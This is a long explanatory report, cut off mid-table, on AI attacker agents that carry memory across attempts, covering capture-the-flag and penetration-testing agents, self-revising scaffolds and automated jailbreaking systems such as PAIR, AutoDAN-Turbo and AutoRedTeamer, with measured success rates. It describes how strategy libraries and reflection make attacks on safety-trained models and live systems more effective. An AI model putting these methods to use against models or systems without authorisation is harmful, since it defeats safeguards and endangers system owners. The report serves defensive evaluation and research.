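# AI attacker agents that learn from experience: memory, measured gains and the consequences for defense

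## Agents, memory and what counts as learning to attack

An AI attacker agent is a program, built around a large language model, that tries to get past the defenses of another system, such as a chatbot with safety training, another company's AI agent or an ordinary web server. Security teams and researchers build these agents to find weaknesses before intruders do, and intruders can build them too. Some agents start every job from the same point. Others keep notes on earlier attempts and read them before the next one. If the notes are useful, a defense that stopped an agent last week may face a better-informed attacker this week. Judging whether the notes help requires a clear definition of "learning", because researchers use the word for several quite different things.

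### How an agent works

A language model takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when software runs it in a loop, carrying out each action the model proposes and returning the result as text so that the model can choose what to do next. This software, called the scaffold, holds the instructions, the tools, the order of work and any memory the agent has. An episode is one complete attempt at a task, from a fresh start to success or giving up. Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*, built several agents for penetration testing, which is attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. In their tests, an episode ended when the agent found the answer, declared the task unsolvable or reached the limit of 50 steps.

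During the episode, the agent tracks its progress in a scratchpad, a running text of its reasoning, its actions and their results, which the scaffold feeds back to the model at every step. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), so Bouchari and colleagues had their agents condense earlier findings when the scratchpad became too long.

An agent loses its scratchpad when the episode ends. *Learning to Self-Evolve* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) writes a model's behavior as π_θ(y | x, c), the probability of output y given problem x. Here θ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and c for its context, meaning the instructions and any other text that comes with the problem. θ stops changing when training ends. If the scaffold also resets c, the agent starts its thousandth episode exactly where it started its first. VentureBeat's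 *Anthropic says it solved the long running AI agent problem* quotes engineers at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, on the same difficulty with coding agents: "each new session begins with no memory of what came before". An agent can carry something into the next episode only if somebody changes θ, or if the scaffold saves some text outside the model and puts it into the next episode's c.

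### What the agents attempt, and why defenders build them

Experiments on attacker agents commonly use one of two kinds of task. The first is jailbreaking, which means finding an input that gets a model to do what its safety training or filters should prevent. Researchers give the attacker a set of requests that the target model should refuse. The attacker reworks them, and a judge (a person, a simple rule or another model) decides whether each response complies. The attack success rate is the share of attempted requests for which the judge decides that the target complied.

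The attack success rate is harder to interpret than it looks. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that it usually counts goals, not individual attacks. If an attacker gets 50 tries at one request and a single try works, many studies score the request as a success. The judge also makes errors. In one of their worked examples, two systems both have a true rate of 50 percent, and the judge is right 80 percent of the time on each. But the measured rates are 60 and 46 percent, because the judge tends to count failures as successes on the first system and to miss real successes on the second.

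Capture-the-flag tasks are computer security exercises in which the organizers hide a string of text, the flag, inside a deliberately vulnerable system. Producing the string proves that the break-in worked. Bouchari and colleagues used 30 of these tasks, each a web application in its own isolated container, as safe and repeatable stand-ins for real attacks. A flag is a good verifier (whatever signals to the agent that an attempt succeeded) because it is much harder to dispute than a judge's opinion. However, each task is guaranteed to contain a vulnerability, and no defender is watching the logs.

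Red teaming is attacking a system to learn about its weaknesses. Sometimes a red team needs only one success, which is enough to show that a flaw exists. At other times it wants to measure something, such as whether this month's version is safer than last month's, and Chouldechova and colleagues criticize this second use. The reasons for automating red teaming are mostly labor and speed. Bouchari and colleagues cite a worldwide shortage of nearly 4.8 million security professionals and note that attackers often start exploiting a vulnerability within 15 minutes of its disclosure. AI developers have another reason, which is to find out what their own models can do, and Anthropic keeps a Frontier Red Team for this purpose. But a red team whose agent forgets everything between runs doesn't test how the defense handles an attacker who returns with notes from earlier attempts.

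### Four things that pass for learning

An agent that fails at a task and later succeeds may not have learned anything, because language models vary their output from one run to the next and each new attempt is another chance to succeed. The simplest agent that Bouchari and colleagues built on GPT-5 attempted each of the 30 challenges three times, with no memory shared between runs. It succeeded in 45 of the 90 attempts, or 50 percent, but it solved 19 of the 30 challenges, or 63 percent, at least once. The agent learned nothing between runs, so the 13-point difference comes from how success is counted.

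If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of K independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. Chouldechova and colleagues apply this formula to a published jailbreak study that in effect allowed 392 tries per request, which means that a request with a 1 percent chance per try succeeds 98 percent of the time. They also took the requests from a large comparison of 17 jailbreak methods and put each one to Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the models tested there, 50 times without any jailbreak. For 83 percent of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. The best jailbreak in the original comparison had scored 88 percent, under a somewhat different judge. They also show that a fair number of the requests were hardly harmful to begin with. Researchers often report such results as pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Because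 pass@k rises with k even when the attempts are independent, the rise is not evidence of learning.

Or the agent may have adjusted within a single episode, reading an error message, dropping one approach and trying another. It keeps these adjustments only in the scratchpad and loses them when the episode ends. Every agent adjusts this way to some degree, since the loop is designed for it. An adaptive attacker, one that changes its approach after seeing how the defense responds, needs only this kind of adjustment.

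The agent may instead have kept a written record of earlier attempts. Two projects from 2023 gave this idea much of its present form, and neither changed the model's weights. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) had an agent write a short analysis of each failed attempt, called a reflection, and added it to the context of the next attempt. *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) gave an agent that plays the video game Minecraft a growing library of small programs that had worked, which it could look up and reuse.

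Shinn and colleagues tested Reflexion on 134 simulated household tasks, such as finding a spatula in a drawer. An agent that just started over after a failure stopped improving between the sixth and seventh rounds. An agent that started over with its reflections kept improving through 12 rounds and solved 130 tasks. Both agents could retry, so retries alone do not explain the gap. However, the agent met the same tasks each time, and learning where the spatula is in one kitchen helps little in the next. Chen and colleagues classify Reflexion as improvement *within* an episode because they treat all the tries at one problem as a single episode. If every fresh start counts as a new episode, Reflexion does carry memory across episodes, but only within one task.

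Wang and colleagues put their agent, Voyager, into a new world with an empty inventory and gave it four tasks it had not seen. It needed about 18 to 21 rounds of prompting per task with its library and about 26 to 36 without it. They then gave the same library to AutoGPT, a different agent program that had solved none of the four tasks, and it succeeded in 4 of 12 trials. The sample is small, with three trials per task, but the results show that one agent can use another's written experience. For defenders, this is probably the most important property of such memory, because an attacker can benefit from practice it did not do itself.

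The last possibility is that someone retrained the model, changing θ. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out that retraining takes a lot of computation, can damage existing abilities and can introduce errors that are hard to roll back. It also requires access to the weights or to a fine-tuning service, while notes work with any model that accepts text. Retraining and notes can overlap. Chen and colleagues trained a small model to rewrite the instructions of a second copy of itself, whose weights stayed fixed. The second copy's accuracy on database questions rose from 57.2 percent with the original instructions to 67.3 percent. It reached 62.2 percent when an untrained copy rewrote the instructions and 65.2 percent when GPT-5 did. Rewriting the instructions without any special training therefore produced about half of the gain, or more with a stronger model.

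In this report, an attacker agent *learns from experience* when it carries memory from one episode to later ones while its weights stay fixed. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) gives much the same definition. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026) that Anthropic's definition excludes weight changes, learning within a single conversation, and compaction, where the model summarizes older parts of a session so that it can keep working.

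An agent with a memory does not necessarily learn from experience. Lorica (2026), in *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep*, notes that an agent can solve 95 percent of its tasks without getting any better at them, and proposes running it beside an identical agent whose memory is wiped between tasks. Only the difference between the two agents' results counts as an effect of memory. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* uses the same comparison in its evaluation. The effect can be small even when the stored notes are correct. One system Lorica describes had stored a rule for every recurring puzzle but selected only six entries before seeing each task, so the selection included the right rule on only 40 of the 154 occasions when it was available.

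### Kinds of memory

An agent that files travel expenses for a company might use several kinds of memory. While it works on a claim, its scratchpad holds a note that the hotel bill is in Swiss francs and still needs converting. The note is no longer needed once the claim is submitted. A record of that single episode might read, "Claim 212, 4 May: the form rejected the receipt, and a smaller file went through." A general lesson leaves out the particulars: "The form rejects large attachments." A skill document is about a page of such guidance on how to file a claim. The scaffold loads it at the start of every episode, and the agent or its maintainers revise it as experience accumulates. A strategy library is a collection of named approaches that the agent looks up when one seems relevant.

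Authors use different terms for agent memory. In *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) distinguish working memory for the current task, experiential memory that improves later problem-solving, and factual memory about users and surroundings. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* instead sorts memory by use into episodic memory of what happened, semantic memory of what is known, and procedural memory of how to act. There is more agreement on the mechanics, which Hu and colleagues divide into three operations. Formation selects what seems worth keeping from an episode. Evolution merges the new entry with old ones, resolves contradictions and discards some material. Retrieval brings relevant entries back into the context when the agent has to act. A system can fail at any of these operations, and the one in Lorica's example failed at retrieval.

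Records of single episodes preserve the evidence, but they are bulky, and *From Memory to Skills* (2026) warns that raw logs often fill the context window with noise. General lessons are shorter and apply more widely, but they typically err by treating an accident as a rule and omitting the circumstances in which it held. A lesson about the expense form's size limit, for example, would be wrong if the form had no limit and was only malfunctioning on 4 May.

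Commercial agents can also learn from experience. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (May 2026) announced "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews an agent's past sessions for recurring mistakes and useful routines, then revises its stored notes. The legal software company Harvey used it to help its agents remember details such as workarounds for awkward file types, and completion rates rose about sixfold in Harvey's own tests. The announcement doesn't give the starting rate, so the increase is hard to interpret.

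Newer models seem to judge better how much to write down. *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构* (杨, 2026) reports an experiment in which Anthropic had its models play a Pokémon game over many thousands of steps. The older Claude Sonnet 3.7 noted down nearly everything, ended up with 413 files and won one badge, the game's mark of progress. Claude Fable 5 kept nine files (Lorica counts ten), mostly plans and rules it had checked, and won four badges. Fable 5 is a much stronger model and would presumably have played better with any notes or none, so the extra badges can't be credited to its notes alone. Comparing a model with a copy of itself whose memory has been wiped would isolate the effect of the notes. 杨 also reports that memory helped less when Anthropic's researchers made the models record only their failures.

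## Learning from failed attempts

Most of an attacker agent's attempts on a hard target fail. The Pokémon experiment suggested that agents learn poorly from records of failure alone, yet several research groups have built attacker agents that improve from little else. Judging their results requires knowing how much the same agent would have gained by simply trying again, and whether a real target would have allowed repeated attempts.

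### Why security tasks suit self-improvement

An agent can learn from an attempt only if it finds out how the attempt ended, and in security it usually does. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) points out that an intruder who has opened a protected file or decrypted a message knows at once that the attack worked. *CyberEvolver* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a captured flag, which either matches or doesn't, with programming, where somebody has to write a thorough set of tests and code that passes them may still contain bugs.

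*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) showed that the benefit of repeated attempts depends heavily on the verifier. A small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, answered each of 128 mathematics problems up to 10,000 times. It produced at least one correct answer for 82.9 percent of the problems with 100 tries per problem, and for 98.4 percent with 10,000. But when a majority vote or a scoring model had to pick the answer, the best improvement over the same range was from 40.5 to 41.4 percent, because neither method could recognize the rare correct answers. An agent hunting for a flag doesn't have this problem, but a jailbreaking agent that relies on a fallible judge has it to some extent.

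The other condition is that a single success can earn enough to cover the cost of many failures. Wei and colleagues note that ransomware alone transfers over a billion dollars a year from victims to attackers, and that software companies pay bounties to people who report flaws. Fan and colleagues add that each success has value on its own, while a maintainer must review an automated code fix before anyone can use it.

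A yes-or-no verifier, however, signals when the agent should stop but not what it should change after a failure. The target's response often doesn't help either. Fan and colleagues observe that a well-protected service may drop the connection or not reply at all after a failed attempt. The agent then has to work out what went wrong from its own records, and if it can't, its next attempt will be no better informed than the last.

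### Targets that reset and targets that remember

An attacker with a copy of a program on their own machine can attack it, fail, restore the original state and try again. They can't do this with a login page that locks the account after several wrong passwords, or a network whose defenders block an address after a suspicious request. Wei and colleagues call targets that an attacker can restore or duplicate "non-stateful" and targets that keep a record of past interactions "stateful". Plainer names are *resettable* and *non-resettable*.

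Whether a target can be reset determines when an attacker can usefully apply computing power. The agent can use it during an attack on a resettable target, both to make more attempts and to study the failures. Wei and colleagues assume that a non-resettable target allows only one attempt, so any improvement has to come beforehand, from practice on other tasks. Real systems often fall between these two categories. Most login pages allow a few failed attempts, and a product installed by thousands of companies is partly resettable because identical copies also count as resettable.

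### What repetition alone achieves

The formula for independent attempts, 1 − (1 − p)^k, requires the chance p of success on a single attempt, which in practice nobody knows. Researchers instead run the agent n times on a task, count the c runs that succeeded and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures. Suppose an agent runs 12 times and succeeds three times. There are 495 ways to choose four of the 12 runs, and 126 of them contain no success, so pass@4 is 1 − 126/495, or about 0.75. Putting the observed rate of 3/12 into the simpler formula gives only 0.68. That shortcut treats a rate estimated from 12 runs as if it were the true one, and on average its answer is too low.

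For a whole set of tasks, researchers average pass@k over the tasks. Brown and colleagues found that the average often follows a curve that can be written as

pass@k ≈ exp(a·k^(−b)), with a below zero and b above zero.

Wei and colleagues print b as negative, which must be a slip, since success would then fall as attempts increased. With a = −1 and b = 0.5, for example, the agent solves 37 percent of tasks in one attempt, 61 percent in four, 78 percent in 16 and 88 percent in 64. The gain from each fourfold increase in attempts shrinks from 24 points to 17 and then to 10.

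Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, traced these diminishing returns to the mixture of easy and hard tasks. On a single task with success chance p per attempt, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially, but much more slowly when p is small. Take one task with p = 0.5 and another with p = 0.001. After ten attempts the agent has almost certainly solved the easier task, but its chance of having solved the harder one is only 1 percent. More attempts can then help only with the harder task, and even 1,000 raise the chance to just 63 percent. A large benchmark contains many such hard tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the average follows this curve of diminishing returns for large k exactly when the number of tasks with tiny success chances follows a matching power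 law.

They found the same pattern in data on jailbreaking, where researchers had tried 159 harmful requests many times against several leading models. The exception was Llama 3 8B Instruct. Every request eventually succeeded against it, so there were no very hard requests left to slow the rise, and the attack success rate grew faster than a power law. At the other extreme, Brown and colleagues gave Pythia, a family of older models, 10,000 tries at each of a set of competitive programming problems, and the models solved none. Repetition helps only when p is not practically zero, and to get further an agent has to raise p itself.

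### Five ways to improve an agent

In a study published in May 2025, Wei and colleagues examined how much an attacker could improve a cyber-offense agent on a small budget, without outside information or help from a stronger model. Earlier safety assessments of such agents commonly varied the number of attempts, and sometimes the length of each, but did not change the agent itself. The study's agent used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an openly available model from 2024, and normally had 20 rounds of interaction per attempt.

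Wei and colleagues used three sets of capture-the-flag tasks. InterCode CTF has 100 tasks from a competition for high school students. They dropped ten that could not be solved and kept 36 of the rest for testing. NYU CTF has 200 tasks from a university's annual competition, and Cybench has 40 from four other competitions. The researchers studied longer and repeated attempts on all three sets, but tested the more elaborate methods only on InterCode CTF.

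Plain repetition, the simplest method, raised success on all three sets, with diminishing returns. Allowing more rounds within an attempt also raised success, up to a point. On the InterCode test tasks, the gains stopped at 40 rounds, and Wei and colleagues often saw the agent repeat the same command without making progress.

Reflection did better. After each failed attempt, the same model read the record of the failure and its own earlier advice, then revised the instructions for the next attempt. This takes only one extra model call per attempt. It counts as learning from experience, but as with Reflexion, the agent learns only about its current task.

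Wei and colleagues also tried self-training, which does change the weights. They trained the model on 33 successful runs from the practice tasks. Five passes through these runs improved results on the test tasks at every number of attempts they measured. Ten passes made the model more likely to solve a practice task on the first try but less likely to solve it within many tries. The model's attempts had become too similar, so when one failed, the others tended to fail too. Self-training can therefore raise p on some tasks while pushing it toward zero on others.

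The fifth method was to have the model redesign the agent's workflow, the order in which it plans, reasons and uses its tools. The model proposed a workflow, received its score on the practice tasks and proposed another. It found better workflows than the original, but the scores varied a lot between proposals, because a single success rate gives little indication of which change helped.

With a fixed budget of eight hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, which cost less than $36, the best method raised the score by more than 40 percent, from 0.58 to above 0.81. The starting score was for a single attempt, but the improved score counts a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeded, so simply repeating attempts would have produced a good part of the gain.

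The comparison between reflection and repetition is more informative. Eight hours allowed up to 33 plain attempts or at most 15 with reflection, yet reflection did better. Extra compute can't explain the difference, since both methods had the same time budget, so the failed attempts evidently held information that improved later ones. However, the test had only 36 tasks, so each one accounts for almost three percentage points, and high school exercises are very different from corporate networks.

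### What newer models changed

The model in that study is now two years old, and newer ones make much better use of a long attempt. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) examined ten models released between April 2025 and April 2026 on 71 capture-the-flag tasks. Each attempt could use up to 50 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. For all ten models, the success rate was still rising at that limit.

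Most of these authors work at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests new models for the British government. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which AISI wrote with the security company Irregular, describes a change that began around November 2025. Earlier models tended to lose track of their work or fail to recover from mistakes, so a larger token budget mostly just raised the cost. More recent models can benefit from 10 to 50 times the usual budget. Each doubling of the budget raises the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points, and about 8 percent of the tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. An attempt at the upper limit cost about $10 on average.

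None of this is learning from experience, because nothing carries over from one attempt to the next. But it does change the baseline that a memory has to improve on. An agent on the 2024 model got stuck after 40 rounds, so notes that helped it start afresh were valuable. A newer agent may notice its mistake and correct it within the same attempt. McFadyen and colleagues found some support for this when they compared spending a fixed budget on one long attempt with spending it on ten shorter ones. Newer models generally gained less from the extra restarts, and on two of the benchmarks some did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. They ran this comparison only on programming, mathematics, medicine and general knowledge, so applying the result to security is a guess.

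The exercises are also becoming too easy to measure gains from learning. AISI reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly every time on the longest tasks in its set of narrow cyber exercises, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. This leaves little room for any learning method to improve the results.

### Rewriting the agent after each failure

CyberEvolver, a system by Fan and colleagues, takes reflection further by revising the agent's whole scaffold after a failed attempt, including its general strategy, its rules for working with the target, how it filters the output it gets back, and a small library of skills. A model condenses the record of the attempt, diagnoses the failure, and then proposes changes. Because one bad diagnosis could misdirect every later attempt, the system keeps several versions of the agent going and drops those that seem to make the least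 progress. The system gets at most 16 attempts per target.

As a baseline, Fan and colleagues ran the unrevised agent 16 times on each target with each of four openly available models. The targets came from NYU CTF, AutoPenBench (33 penetration tests) and CVEBench (40 real vulnerabilities). CVEBench gives the agent a description of the flaw in its "one-day" setting but not in its "zero-day" setting. The table gives the percentage of targets solved, averaged over the four models.

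| Benchmark | Original agent, 1 attempt | 4 attempts | 16 attempts | CyberEvolver, up to 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NYU CTF | 19.3 | 24.9 | 25.7 | 38.1 |
| AutoPenBench | 32.4 | 43.7 | 44.7 | 65.9 |
| CVEBench, zero-day | 14.9 | 16.6 | 16.9 | 30.6 |
| CVEBench, one-day | 18.9 | 27.0 | 30.6 | 37.5 |

Giving the original agent 16 attempts instead of four raised its score by only 1.4 percentage points on average. CyberEvolver beat the 16-attempt score by an average of 13.6 percentage points, and it scored higher in all 16 combinations of model and benchmark. The average is raised by a gain of 39.3 points by the weakest model on AutoPenBench, and the median gain is about ten points. CyberEvolver's advantage was smallest in the one-day setting of CVEBench, the only setting where more attempts alone still noticeably improved the original agent's score.

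Fan and colleagues describe an NYU CTF task that only 4.1 percent of the 1,096 teams solved in the original competition. The unrevised agent spent its whole attempt on an approach that could not work. By the third round of revisions, the agent had identified the right weakness, and it solved the task in 18 steps. This case illustrates how revisions can raise p, although they naturally chose one that went well.

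Not all written experience seems to help. Fan and colleagues also tested ACE, an existing method in which the agent keeps a textual playbook of advice. With a separate playbook for each target and the model Kimi-K2.5, ACE solved 43.2 percent of NYU CTF in 16 attempts, slightly more than the 39.6 percent that the original agent solved by repetition. On AutoPenBench, ACE solved 54.5 percent, less than the 60.6 percent from repetition. CyberEvolver solved 54.7 percent of NYU CTF and 72.7 percent of AutoPenBench. Fan and colleagues think it did better because it can change working parts of the agent as well as the advice the agent reads, and because it maintains several versions of the agent at once, and both explanations are plausible.

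CyberEvolver also used 17.5 percent fewer tokens than 16 runs of the original agent, so its better results didn't come from using more tokens. Some of the saving may be because it stops as soon as it solves a target. Given what AISI found about newer models, a harder test would give the original agent the whole token budget in one long attempt. Controls for extra compute matter in any experiment on memory. The bigger limitation is that CyberEvolver learns about one target at a time. Fan and colleagues did not study whether a revised agent does better on the next target, which is what systems with a longer memory, such as Co-RedTeam, try to achieve.

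### Lessons that carry over to new tasks

*SELFOP* (Ullah, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) did test new targets, using CyberGym, a benchmark of real flaws in open-source software that developers have since fixed. The agent receives a description of a flaw and the vulnerable source code, and must produce an input that triggers the flaw. An automatic check then runs the input on both the unfixed and fixed versions of the program.

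The system stores the agent's experience in a skill document and leaves the model and the rest of the scaffold unchanged. After each batch of practice tasks, the model reviews every attempt. Without looking at the document, it first identifies what the agent did wrong. It then considers which instruction caused the mistake or failed to prevent it. The system keeps lessons that recur across several tasks and discards those with little support. If the document already contains a lesson, the system sharpens the existing wording instead of adding a near-duplicate. It stops when few new lessons appear.

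With fewer than 200 practice tasks, this raised GPT-5.4-mini's success rate from 38 to 55 percent on 80 tasks it had not seen. The larger GPT-5.4 improved from 49 to 67.5 percent. The agent had only one attempt per task, so repeated tries can't explain the gains. Repeating the evaluation of one document three times changed the score by only two or three points, so luck is unlikely to explain gains of 17 and 18.5 points. The improved small model also scored higher than the original large one, but that result is less certain because the difference is only about five tasks.

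Most of the additions to the document were procedural. They told the agent how to get started, what counts as proof that an input works, and when not to submit one. That probably explains why the lessons also worked for a different model. With the document that GPT-5.4 had written, GPT-5.4-mini solved 65 percent of the tasks, ten points more than with its own. GPT-5.4 reached 62 percent with the smaller model's document. Voyager's library had already helped another agent in Minecraft, and this is the same kind of transfer in security work. For defenders, this means that restricting access to the strongest models doesn't necessarily stop attackers from using those models' lessons with weaker ones.

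While reviewing its practice attempts, the model could consult the original bug report, the developers' fix and a trace of the crash. An attacker looking for an unknown flaw has none of these for that flaw. When Ullah and colleagues withheld them and told the model only whether each attempt had succeeded, GPT-5.4-mini improved from 36 to 45 percent, roughly half the gain it made with them. An agent can use the finished document on a new task without seeing the fix, but even the test tasks came with a description of the flaw. The experiment therefore measures how well an agent learns to reproduce *known* flaws and provides little evidence about finding new ones.

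### From practice to live systems

All of these experiments used targets that the researchers could reset, and reflection and CyberEvolver depend on it, since every revision needs a fresh attempt at the same target. A simple calculation gives an idea of how much they would lose elsewhere. Let each attempt succeed with probability p, and let each failure get the attacker shut out for good with probability q. The chance of eventually succeeding is then

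p / (1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)).

If each attempt has a probability p of 0.1 of succeeding and the target never locks anyone out, an attacker who keeps trying will eventually succeed. If every failure carries a 50 percent chance of a permanent lockout, the chance of ever succeeding drops to 18 percent. An attacker who has doubled p to 0.2 by practicing elsewhere has a 33 percent chance under the same lockout rule. The calculation leaves out a lot, including what the attacker might learn between attempts, but it shows why lockouts reduce the value of retries much more than the value of preparation.

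On this reasoning, SelfOp's results are more relevant to live systems than the larger numbers from Wei and colleagues or from CyberEvolver, because SelfOp improved the first attempt at an unfamiliar task. But preparation takes more time and money. Self-training used 7.1 of the eight hours of chip time in the study by Wei and colleagues, and a single pass through all of CyberGym costs about $3,000.

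Preparation also works best on a faithful copy of the target. AISI gave several leading models two weeks on a staging version of its own research platform, a near-copy used for testing. The models helped its teams find several real problems, including an undiscovered error in the cloud setup that would have let an intruder impersonate other users. Practice on a copy can therefore expose weaknesses in a real system. But AISI owned the platform and could build the copy with inside knowledge. Wei and colleagues assume that an attacker can gather enough information to imitate a target, but an outsider's imitation may lack the details needed to find such weaknesses.

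Exercises also leave out defenders. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) criticizes capture-the-flag tasks for being unrealistic and representing defensive monitoring poorly, and describes AISI's move toward larger practice networks with defensive tools. The UK Government's *When AI leaves the lab* (2026) likewise cautions that tests in synthetic environments give "a limited understanding of real-world use". An agent that has practiced only in unmonitored environments has no reason to avoid mistakes that would alert defenders, and its lessons may even encourage them.

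If the newest models need fewer restarts in security work, as they do in programming and mathematics, a target that can't be reset would hinder them less than it hindered the 2024 model. The Last Ones, a practice network at AISI, would take a human expert about 20 hours to complete. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens, but some now finish it in a single long attempt. On a monitored network, an attempt of that length would also leave many log entries, which defenders would have to read in time to stop the attack.

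## Strategy libraries in automated jailbreaking

SelfOp's skill document held general advice on how to work, while jailbreaking agents more often keep a strategy library. Chatbots suit learning from experience because each new conversation normally starts from the same state. But success is determined by a fallible judge rather than a captured flag, so the judge's mistakes can end up in the library.

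### Attackers that kept nothing

In PAIR, an automated attacker from October 2023, one language model writes a prompt and a second model, the target, answers it. If a judge decides that the target didn't comply, the attacker model reads the prompt, the response and the verdict, and tries again. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) tested PAIR on 100 requests, with at most 90 queries for each, spread over 30 separate conversations that shared no information. PAIR succeeded on 88 percent of requests against Vicuna-13B, an open model, and 48 percent against GPT-4, but on only 4 percent against Llama 2 and none against Claude 2. Successes against Vicuna took 10 queries on average, while an earlier method that searched for effective strings of characters used about 256,000 per request.

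PAIR began every request with an empty history, so it could not use information from earlier requests. Some of that information would probably have been useful, because prompts that worked against GPT-4 also worked against GPT-3.5 in 65 percent of cases and against Gemini Pro in 44 percent, although they almost never worked against Llama 2.

TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), also from 2023, explored several lines of attack at once and dropped the weaker ones, but it too treated each request separately. Rainbow Teaming (2024) used a fixed list of eight strategies written by people. In *AutoDAN-Turbo*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) objected that PAIR and TAP had no knowledge of jailbreaking to guide them, and that a human-written list could contain only what its designers had thought of. Their system writes its own list. Researchers now use the three older methods mainly as baselines.

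### How AutoDAN-Turbo builds its library

AutoDAN-Turbo, from October 2024, has an attacker model, a target and a scorer, which rates how far each response goes toward fulfilling the harmful request. The system logs every prompt, response and score. A summarizer model then compares pairs of attempts. If one scored 2 and the other 6, the summarizer describes what changed between the two prompts, names and briefly defines the change, and adds it to the library with an example. Liu and colleagues define a strategy as any added text that raises the score.

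The system files each strategy under the response that the lower-scoring attempt received. When the target later gives a similar response to a different request, the system retrieves the strategies filed there and ranks them by how much they raised the score before. If the best one brought a large improvement, the attacker model is instructed to use it. If the improvements were moderate, it may combine several strategies, and if they were small, it is instructed to avoid the listed strategies and devise a new one. The first attempt at each request uses no retrieved strategies because there is no response to look up yet.

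The agent started with an empty library and practiced on 50 requests. It went through the 400 requests of HarmBench, a standard test set, five times while still adding strategies. Liu and colleagues then froze the library and ran the final test on the same 400 requests. This overlap could have inflated the results, but the attack success rate fell by less than 4 percent on requests from other datasets, so the agent hadn't merely memorized HarmBench.

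Across eight target models, AutoDAN-Turbo reached an average attack success rate of 57.7 percent, compared with 33.1 percent for Rainbow Teaming, 26.0 percent for TAP and 22.8 percent for PAIR. The "74.3% higher" in the abstract is the relative improvement over Rainbow Teaming, and the absolute difference is about 25 percentage points. The success rate was highest against GPT-4 Turbo, at 88.5 percent, and much lower against Llama 2 7B, at 34.3 percent. In a wider comparison, it was only 1.6 percent against Claude 2.1, slightly below PAIR. All of these targets date from 2023 or early 2024, so the results reflect the safety training of that time.

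Repetition alone doesn't explain the difference, because Liu and colleagues gave the other methods the same total number of iterations. However, PAIR and TAP differ from AutoDAN-Turbo in more than memory, so the comparison can't isolate what the library contributed. In the final test, AutoDAN-Turbo needed an average of 6.7 queries for a successful attack, against about 52 for PAIR and TAP, though this leaves out the work of building the library.

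### Using a library on other models

To test whether a strategy library works on other models, Liu and colleagues built a small library of 21 strategies with Llama 2 7B and froze it. With Llama 2 7B as the attacker, the success rate was 27.5 percent against Llama 2 7B itself and between 31.8 and 48.0 percent against six other targets. Other attacker models using the same library reached 32 to 34 percent against Llama 2 7B. The strategies evidently still worked when the target changed, but some of the other targets may have been easier to jailbreak, and only a run with an empty library could show how much the strategies helped.

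In the same experiment, a stronger attacker model had more success with the same library. Against Llama 3 8B, the frozen library achieved a success rate of 39.2 percent when Llama 2 7B used it and 57.0 percent when Llama 3 70B did. Letting the agents continue to add strategies raised success rates by at most five percentage points. Llama 2 7B added no strategies against any target, so a weak model can apparently use a library that it is unable to extend.

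People can also add strategies to a library. Liu and colleagues gave AutoDAN-Turbo seven human-designed strategies from academic papers. When they added them at the start, the success rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 88.5 to 90.2 percent. When they added them after the agent had stopped finding new strategies, it rose to 93.4 percent, probably because the library by then held more strategies to combine them with.

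### AutoRedTeamer: statistics on what works

*AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, March 2025) divides automated jailbreaking between two agents. One searches recent papers for attack methods that seem new and effective, writes code for them, and adds those that pass a trial to a toolbox. The other chooses attacks from the toolbox and carries them out. In the experiments, the toolbox started with four attacks by human authors and grew by eight.

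The attacking agent has three memories. Its short-term memory lists what it has already tried on the current request. Its long-term memory stores earlier requests with the attacks it chose for them, and the agent looks up the ones that resemble the current request. The third holds running statistics on how often each attack has succeeded, how many queries it needs and how often the agent has used it. The agent also tracks which sequences of attacks have worked. The statistics on each attack build up over many uses, whereas AutoDAN-Turbo ranks a strategy by the improvement between two attempts.

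Zhou and colleagues compared the system with its predecessors on 240 HarmBench requests. The table gives attack success rates in percent and the number of model calls each method needed.

| Method | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o | Mixtral 8x7B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Calls per request | Calls beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 60 | 53 | 81 | 4 | 25–27 | none |
| TAP | 60 | 66 | 88 | 5 | 632–762 | none |
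| Rainbow Teaming | 18 | 16 | 71 | 0 | 4 | 6,000 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 67 | 76 | 96 | 2 | 3–258 | 60,000 |
| AutoRedTeamer | 82 | 69 | 96 | 28 | 9–16 | 82 |

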